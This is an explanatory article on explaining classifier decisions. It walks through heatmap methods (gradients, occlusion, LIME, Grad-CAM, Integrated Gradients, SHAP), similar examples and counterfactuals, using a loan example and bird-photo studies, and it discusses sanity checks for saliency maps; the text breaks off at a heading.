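# Heatmaps, similar examples and counterfactuals: three ways to explain a model's decision

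## The question and three kinds of answer

Research on explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or identify the bird in a photograph as one of two hundred species. People who build a classifier, use it or are affected by its decisions may want to know why it made a particular decision.

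Three kinds of answer recur in the literature. The first gives each part of the input an importance score, a number meant to show how much that part influenced the output. A heatmap displays these scores as colours over an image or text. The second presents examples from the model's training data. The third is a counterfactual, a version of the input changed as little as possible so that the model decides differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, uses "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into contributions from its features (the separate items of the input), and "explanation" for the wider category that also includes examples and counterfactuals.

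Part of the demand for explanations is legal. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation. Lawyers still argue over how to read such provisions, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) takes it as clear that an explanation must rest on what the model computes and on the case in question, and that a developer cannot simply invent one.

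### From an input to a decision

A classifier for two classes applies a function *f* to the input *x* to get a numerical score, *f(x)*. It then compares the score with a threshold, choosing one class if the score is at least 0 and the other if it is below. With more than two classes, the model typically computes a score for each and picks the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, which for two classes is where *f(x)* = 0. If the score is a weighted sum of two features, the boundary is a straight line across a plane, with one class on each side. In a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple numerical operations, the boundary can curve through thousands of dimensions, too many to draw.

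The function comes from training. Developers collect training examples, each paired with the answer they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the average error over those examples as small as it can. Every decision therefore depends on the input and, through the parameters, on the training examples. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use this to point out that two common explanations are incomplete. A heatmap over a photograph of a zebra may mark the stripes without showing whether the model learned about stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns in the training set. A list of the training images that most affected the decision doesn't show which region of those images mattered.

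A network also provides a way to compare inputs. Each layer turns a photograph into a new list of numbers, and the list from a late layer gives the photograph's position in the latent space, where inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. Any explanation based on similarity requires a choice of where to measure it. According to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, distance between raw inputs reflects the data more than the model, so many methods measure distance in the latent space instead.

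### A refused loan

Take a bank whose model scores each application on three features, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.2 × years in job − 1.5

The bank approves the loan when the score is at least 0. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 1 year in the job. The score is 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the bank refuses.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
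|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.2 | |
| This applicant | 40 | 15 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Average applicant | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Typical spread | 20 | 4 | 3 | |

The typical spread is how far applicants usually lie from the average on that feature. It makes the three features comparable. An extra 3 thousand in income is a small difference among people whose incomes typically vary by 20 thousand, while 3 more years in the job is an ordinary difference between applicants.

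This model is a good test case because people can understand it without a special method. Its whole formula fits on one line, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

Importance scores might show the applicant that, compared with the average applicant, their short time in the job lowered their score most, and that their income and debt lowered it too. Similar examples would show them past applicants whose income, debt and time in the job were close to theirs, with the bank's decision on each. A counterfactual might be that they would have got the loan if their income had been higher by a certain amount, with the same debt and time in the job. Both the importance scores and the counterfactual would be true of the same refusal, but an applicant who saw only the scores would focus on their time in the job, while one who saw only the counterfactual would focus on their income.

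Loans have been the stock example of a counterfactual since Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their version, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual, by their definition, changes the real values as little as possible and holds every other variable constant. They suggest offering several, because some facts about a person cannot change and so the closest counterfactual is not always the most helpful. Counterfactuals appeal to banks because a bank can give one to an applicant without disclosing its formula.

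### A photograph of a bird

Images are harder because a pixel, unlike a debt, has no meaning of its own. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a photograph that a classifier labels as a crested auklet, a small seabird. A heatmap might mark the crown, slender neck and coloured beak as the regions that counted towards "auklet". The counterfactual explanation is that the classifier would have answered "red-faced cormorant" if the beak had looked like the one in a photograph of that species. The two species share much of what the heatmap marks, so the heatmap is a poor guide to why the classifier chose auklet over cormorant.

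An explanation by similar examples would show the user the training photographs of crested auklets that the model treats as closest to the new one. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) showed an explanation worded roughly like this to 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They also tried a prototype version, in which boxes on the photograph mark the parts that resemble parts of training photographs, such as a beak matched to a beak. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to the app's models.

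The term "examples" covers several things, which the decision boundary helps to distinguish. Similar examples are the training examples nearest to the case. Prototypes represent a whole class and usually sit where that class is dense. An influential example is one whose removal or reweighting would change the model's output on the case. It need not resemble the case, and Poché and colleagues picture it as a point that bends the boundary. A counterfactual lies just across the boundary from the case. If the method accepts only real training examples, the counterfactual is the nearest one on the other side.

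### One decision or the whole model

The sentences above each explain a decision about one applicant or one photograph, and researchers call such explanations local. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across its inputs, as the formula does for the bank's model. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a common substitute for opaque models, which is to train something simple, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the original's outputs. The imitation will miss some cases. Generalizing from local explanations of a deep network is also risky, because what holds for one input may not hold for the next. In the bank's model, what holds for one applicant does carry over to others, because a year in the job has the same weight for everybody.

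Most heatmaps and counterfactuals are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model without changing it. The alternative is a model whose own computation is the explanation, such as the loan formula or a network that reaches its answer by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. Liao and Varshney observe that opaque models tend to perform better on many tasks, but that readable models can often match them when the data is well structured and the features are meaningful. Tables of incomes and debts fit that description, unlike photographs.

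In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that a built-in explanation must be correct. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language-processing networks weight the words of a text. Some researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation until others showed reasons to doubt it.

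### Faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Researchers call it plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component, trained on reasons written by people, writes out reasons for a model's decision. The text reads well but may have no connection to how the model decided. They think the worst case may be a judge who mistakes such a text for the model's actual reasoning about whether a defendant will reoffend.

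An explanation can also look silly and still be accurate, if the model itself is bad. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. Saying that the believer would have trusted the person less under another star sign is an accurate explanation, even though the belief is silly. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look bad, so people who prefer sensible-looking explanations will tend to discard the ones that would have shown them the problem.

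Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. An explanation can also improve people's work without being faithful. They imagine a heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the marks would not show what the model had used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore distinguishes between faithfulness, plausibility, and utility (whether the explanation helps people reach their goal). Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even for a given region of inputs.

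Even a perfectly faithful explanation may leave people knowing little more than before. Günther and colleagues define informativeness mathematically. Suppose someone knows that a model belongs to a certain family of functions and learns its output on one input. Many functions in the family still fit that output. An explanation is informative if the functions that also fit the explanation form a less complex set, where complexity is roughly the set's capacity to match random noise. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative when the function is known only to be differentiable (to have a definite slope everywhere), but become informative once there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

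In the loan example, a person who knows that the score is a weighted sum and that this applicant got −0.8 can work out the weight on income from one counterfactual about income. If they know nothing about the model's form, they learn only the decision at one other income and can infer almost nothing about the incomes in between.

### Four things to check

People want explanations to answer different questions. Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 such questions, which a team including Liao drew from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. The questions fall into nine groups, among them why, why not, what if, how to get a different prediction, and how well the model performs. In their scheme, importance scores suit a "why" question, and counterfactuals suit "how to get a different prediction". This matches methods to questions, but experiments are needed to test whether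 the person then judges or acts any better. Those experiments mostly concern four things that a user may want to check.

One is whether the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. A hospital's marker on an X-ray can be a shortcut if that hospital treated sicker patients. Bacha and George also mention that a model may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel when most training photographs of cows show grass. Such a cue could not be hidden in the bank's model, but the bird classifier could be using the sea behind the auklet.

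A user may also want to know what the model will do on other cases. Kim and colleagues report that some of Merlin's users had already tried to find out by trimming a recording or removing the location and watching the answer change. The equivalent for a loan officer would be to guess what the model will decide on the next application before seeing its decision.

Whether the decision is right is another question. The score of −0.8 determines what the bank's model decides, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Several Merlin users said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app, and that a heatmap highlighting the right parts of the bird would make them more confident. That confidence would be justified only if such heatmaps are less common when the app is wrong.

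The last question is what would change the decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to give people grounds to contest a decision and advice on how to get a better one next time. Recourse is the usual name for what an affected person can do to get a different decision, and it matters most to someone like the refused applicant. It also came up with the birds, when one Merlin user, unimpressed by the heatmap and the similar photographs, asked, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

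## How importance scores and heatmaps are computed

The weights in the bank's formula are poor importance scores because they depend on the units of each feature. Time in the job has the largest weight, 0.2, and income the smallest, 0.05, but a weight is only the change in the score per unit of a feature. If the bank recorded income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the weight on income would fall to 0.00005 and every decision would stay the same. The weights are also identical for all applicants, so they can't show that this applicant's single year in the job was unusually short.

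"Importance" can mean several things, and the model alone does not determine which meaning is right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that a method has to score every part of the input but has only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up correctly. Each method therefore has to measure something more specific than importance.

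### The gradient

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. In the bank's model, the gradient is the list of weights, but in a deep network it varies from input to input because the function is nonlinear.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. For images close to a given photograph, they approximated the class score as a weighted sum of the pixels, with each pixel weighted by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. Small changes to the pixels with the steepest slopes affect the score most. Backpropagation, which also computes slopes during training, gives the slopes for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network.

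A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature contributed a lot to the score. Suppose a lender's score equals an applicant's savings up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. For someone with savings of 2, the gradient is 0 because a small change in savings would not change the score. But with no savings, their score would have been 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used a function of this shape in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against relying on gradients alone.

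### Occlusion

Occlusion measures how much a model's output changes when part of the input is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to check whether a network was recognizing objects or their surroundings. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

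The result depends on what replaces the hidden part, because the network also reacts to the grey square. Wang and colleagues note that a drop may come from losing an important feature or from noise added by the removal, and that it is hard to tell which. Occlusion can also miss parts that duplicate each other. If a bird classifier needs only one visible eye, covering either eye alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

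### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many parts at once and looks for a pattern in the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works on any classifier:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), or the text into words.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out or words deleted.
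3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, using only a handful of the parts. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The fit minimizes the total of π(z) × (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² over the copies *z*, where *f* is the model, *g* is the weighted sum and π(z) is the closeness weight. A LIME score therefore describes the simple formula that best approximates the model near this input, and the user decides how far from the input still counts as near.

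Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. First, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why. Second, if the model's function curves sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will approximate it well. The user can at least measure how well the sum fits the model's outputs on the copies.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that shows where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last layer of such filters, where the filters tend to respond to object parts and the grids still preserve position. For each feature map, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages these into one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals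 to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × mapₖ)

The heatmap shows where the network found features that raise the score of a chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, whereas some earlier pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both. The heatmap is coarse, however. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. They acknowledge that such a map locates the cat but does not show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular, and they combine it with a finer map that shows the stripes.

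### Integrated Gradients

The lender who stops counting savings above 1 shows why it can help to look beyond the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline *x′*, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input *x*. For a photograph, this produces a series of images that brighten from black to the original. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

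IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As savings go from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in savings gives ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in the lender's score. Each feature's result is its share of the change in output between the baseline and the input when all features move together at a steady pace. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

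Because each pixel's score is multiplied by its change from the baseline, a pixel that is the same in the baseline and the photograph gets a score of zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) observes that with a black baseline, black pixels can never appear on the map. Even if a network recognized a bird entirely by its black feathers, the heatmap would not mark them.

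### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory, published in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features under the name SHAP. Start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to the values in the case at hand, and note how far the output moves at each step. A feature's contribution may depend on which others came before it, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

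φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* runs over the sets of features that could come before feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* have their actual values.

In the bank's model the order makes no difference. Switching income from the average of 50 to the applicant's 40 lowers the score by 0.5, whatever the debt is. For any weighted sum of this kind, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also states, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average:

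- income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
- debt: −0.10 × (15 − 10) = −0.5
- years in job: 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8

The total is −1.8, the difference between the applicant's −0.8 and the average applicant's 1.0. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would give the same three numbers from the same baseline.

The methods disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a lender uses it to score applicants on income and collateral, and one applicant has an income of 1 and collateral of 3, with a baseline of 0 for both.

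| Method | What the score measures | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output for a slight rise in this feature | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Loss of output if this feature alone drops to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change as both grow in proportion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average share over both orders of adding them | ½ | ½ |

All four rows are correct. More collateral wouldn't help this applicant, but losing all of it would ruin their application. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, call the choice between its result and Shapley's somewhat subjective.

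Computing exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three features to more than a million for 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which samples combinations and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but chooses the closeness weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

Methods also differ in how they fill in a feature whose actual value has not yet been included. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a moving company whose model hires every man and no woman. In its data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, against an average of 0.9. If the method draws missing values from the whole dataset, being male gets the full 0.1 and lifting gets 0. If it draws them only from people who share the features already known, each gets 0.05, because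 knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. The second set of scores would make a model that considers only sex appear to give equal weight to lifting ability. Lundberg and Lee's formal definition of SHAP uses this second, conditional approach, while KernelSHAP normally uses the first.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. They trained a weighted sum to predict the progression of diabetes, and it gave zero weight to 7 of its 10 features. The conditional version still gave those features scores. They also show that if nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, the conditional version splits the total equally among the features. The refused applicant would then get −0.6 for each feature, whatever the weights.

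### Completeness, linearity and the case for axioms

The bank's three scores add up to the gap they explain. This property is called completeness, and it requires the scores to sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline (or the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). Linearity requires that if a model's output is *a* times one function plus *b* times another, each feature's score is *a* times its score for the first plus *b* times its score for the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a related definition of linearity, under which each feature in a model that adds up separate functions of single features must get the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Occlusion isn't complete, since its scores in the collateral example add up to 2 for an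 output of 1.

Proponents rely on such axioms because no one knows the true scores for a deep network, so a strange heatmap may reflect a strange model or a bad method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every experimental test they could think of failed to distinguish these two causes from a third, that the test itself had fed the network unnatural images. An axiom at least rules out certain faults of the method in advance, for every model. Completeness also makes the sizes of the scores meaningful, which matters when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium. In a chemistry network, it let Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

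Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: completeness, a score of zero for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score may not fall. In a small experiment, people who knew how a simple scoring rule worked divided the credit in a way much closer to SHAP's than to that of LIME or another method, DeepLIFT. This is some evidence that Shapley's division seems fair to people, but it doesn't show that heatmap users need a fair division.

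The uniqueness claims are weaker than they look. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that Shapley's theorem does little to single out one method, because the game it applies to can be defined in so many ways. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves new versions under different sets of axioms. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

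### The choice of baseline

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the common baselines: all zeros, the average of the population, a sample of training examples, or something suited to the data, such as a blurred copy of an image. For the loan, suppose that applicants in their first year of a job have an average income of 45 and an average debt of 5. The refused applicant's scores then depend heavily on the comparison:

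| Baseline (income, debt, years) | Baseline output | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 10, 5) | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Average first-year employee (45, 5, 1) | 0.45 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | −1.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |

Across the rows, time in the job goes from being the most important feature to being irrelevant, and then to counting slightly in the applicant's favour, even though every row satisfies completeness. Merrick and Taly conclude that scores explain a prediction only in contrast to the chosen reference inputs, so the choice should depend on what the person wants to know. An applicant who wonders why colleagues hired at the same time got their loans needs the second row.

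Images have no such natural comparison group. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero, such as a black image. But black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent maps, according to *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025). A common remedy is to average over several baselines. That paper proposes giving more weight to baselines that produce more faithful explanations, which requires a reliable measure of faithfulness.

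The scores also depend on which output the method divides among the inputs. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for models that can report log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. If the bank applies Shapley's rule to its decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, with the average applicant as the baseline, time in the job gets −⅔ and income and debt get −⅙ each. The share for time in the job rises from 44% to 67% of the total.

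### From numbers to a coloured picture

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a method that scores the input directly produces three scores per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three. Their maps show where the network is sensitive but not whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class. Losing this information can matter. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, they coloured positive scores green and negative ones red. The edges of the lesions came out positive and their interiors negative, whereas a map without signs would have shown the lesions as uniformly important.

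Software then usually scales the colours so that the highest score in each picture gets the strongest colour. The same red can therefore mark a large influence in one image and a tiny one in another. Cut-offs remove further information. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the cells above 15% of the maximum and boxed the largest connected region, which leaves out any second region that the network used. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels as the core of the object, a rule that selects the same share of every image even if the scores are almost equal everywhere.

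Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, so many methods average the maps from several slightly noisy copies of the image. The average is easier to read, but it doesn't show how much the scores varied between copies. Enlarging a Grad-CAM grid to the size of the photograph also smooths the map, adding soft outlines that the network didn't compute.

### Scores for words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because it outputs a whole text instead of one class score, researchers must first turn that text into a number. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the complete answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Any of the usual methods can then divide this number among the prompt's tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026)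 compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one position could hold any token in the vocabulary. This keeps the prompt the same length and avoids the odd sentences that deleting a token creates.

Single words are often too small a unit to score. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the segments. It removes segments at random, asks the model for ten responses to each shortened prompt, counts how many pass a test such as containing "no", and fits KernelSHAP to the results. In one example, GPT-4o-mini advised against a restaurant for a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence-level scores highlighted the two relevant sentences. After the user split these into phrases, the scores showed that the model had relied on steak tartare being the only dish, and a fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

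Scoring is more complicated for models that write out their reasoning, because the final answer also depends on text the model itself produced. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each earlier token, including those the model generated, influences each new token, then averages these scores to measure influence between sentences.

### Speed, access and location

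These methods remain popular for practical reasons. A gradient map or a Grad-CAM map takes about as long as running the network forwards and backwards once. LIME is slower. In 2016 it needed under 3 seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes for a large image network. Most of the methods need no training data, which a hospital or bank may be unable to share, although SHAP usually needs at least a sample of data as a baseline. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP don't need the model's parameters, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial system.

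Heatmaps also mark a location, so an eye specialist can check the marked spot on a retinal photograph for a lesion without knowing anything about gradients. How much the mark reveals about the network depends on whether the heatmap passes tests of faithfulness.

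## What a highlighted feature does and does not show

People often take a bright region in a heatmap to mean that the model relied on that region and would have decided differently without it. For the photograph of the auklet, they would conclude that the classifier used the beak and would have given another label if the beak had been missing. That conclusion follows only if four things are true. The map must depend on the trained model. Changing a feature with a high score must have a large effect. Removing the feature must be a fair way to measure that effect. And the user must be able to identify what the evidence was from its location.

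### Maps from untrained networks

An edge detector is a program that traces the outlines in an image, using no training data and no classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares its output with heatmaps side by side and shows that the two can look strikingly similar. A neat outline of a bird therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap reflects anything the network learned about birds. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that deliberately damage the model and check whether the map changes.

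In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computed the map again at each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a map looks the same for either of these altered networks as for the properly trained one, it can't help anyone find a fault in the model. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it didn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

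Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. This variant of the gradient method drops negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps crisper. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to show the tiger cat's stripes, also failed.

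In the Integrated Gradients maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The scores also depend on each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. A map without signs would therefore have looked much the same before and after randomization.

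Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result might come from the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, and photographs in the standard collections tend to show one object in the middle. Even an untrained network can respond more to the object than to the background, so the maps for the trained and untrained networks could look alike even if both are correct.

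To check this, Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, a network had to say whether half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. A third task paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. The untrained network's maps marked both photographs, and the trained network's maps marked the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all three tasks. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to be used for choosing between methods.

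The two sets of results are compatible, because a failure on one task does not show that a method is insensitive to the model in general (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). This is only partly reassuring for users, though. Many photographs do have one object in the middle, and on those a Guided Backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Even if the map is correct, the user can't learn about the network's training from it.

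### How researchers use the tests now

The randomization test also has faults. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that it conflicts with another test of maps, which blurs the highest-scoring regions of the image in turn and measures how far the class probability falls. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on the blurring test but worse on the randomization test.

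Binder and colleagues found two causes. First, the test gives a higher score for any change in the map, including change that comes from noise. A method that produced pure noise would score very well, because two patterns of noise don't resemble each other, and gradient maps are noisy. Second, randomizing the last layers leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers built on them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. In some photographs, the grass and the surface of a lake stayed unmarked after they randomized the later layers.

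*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the sanity check. One averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the parameters starting from the input end. The other measures whether the map becomes more disordered once all the parameters are random, rather than comparing maps. With the second version, none of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

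The original test is still widely used. Software libraries include it, for example as DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric*, which reports the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization (1 if both rank the pixels' importance in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated). Recent papers tend to run it as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' objections.

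The choice of measure can change the result of a randomization test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), by one measure, a medical-image model's built-in map looked nearly unchanged after randomization, with a similarity of 0.963 out of 1. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The result also depends on the model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting network, where it did fairly well despite its poor reputation from 2018.

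*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why the test is still worth running. It compares Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, on a classifier of crop diseases. After the final classifying layer was randomized, Grad-CAM's correlation with its original map fell to 0.39, while SmoothGrad's was still 0.75. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots, so anyone judging the methods by that alone would have chosen the one that depended less on what the classifier had learned. The paper advises caution about SmoothGrad's success because much of its map came from the structure of the image.

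Passing is a low bar in any case. A program that used the network's parameters to generate random colours would pass easily.

### What a score predicts about a change

The refused loan applicant's income and debt both scored −0.5 against the average applicant, but the applicant needs a higher income and a lower debt to get the loan. A score's sign shows whether the present value raises or lowers the output compared with the baseline, not which way to change that value. In the bank's model, the direction is easy to find. Dividing each score by the applicant's difference from the average gives the feature's weight, and the weight's sign shows the direction. The applicant earns 10 less than average, so the weight on income is −0.5 / −10 = 0.05. They owe 5 more than average, so the weight on debt is −0.5 / 5 = −0.10.

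This stops working when the model's function curves. Take a model with one feature and the output *f(x)* = *x*² − *x*, and a person with *x* = 1, whose output is 0. The baseline is a population spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. In that population the average of *x* is 0 and the average of *x*² is 0.75, so the average output is 0.75. With a single feature, completeness leaves only one possible score:

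SHAP score = *f*(1) − average output = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

The slope at this point is 2*x* − 1 = +1. Raising *x* to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. Dividing the score by the gap from the average, as with the loan, gives −0.75, which has the wrong sign. The score is correct as a comparison with the population, since many people in it have a negative *x* and a high output, but it is useless for deciding which way this person should change *x*.

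The example comes from a family of functions, *axⁿ* − *x*, that Bilodeau and colleagues use to show that such errors are common. If *a* is drawn at random from a standard bell curve, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For *n* = 2 and the baseline above, the score is positive only if *a* is more than 4, while the slope is positive if *a* is more than ½. The signs therefore differ when *a* is between ½ and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws.

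Users may not get consistent scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The theorem

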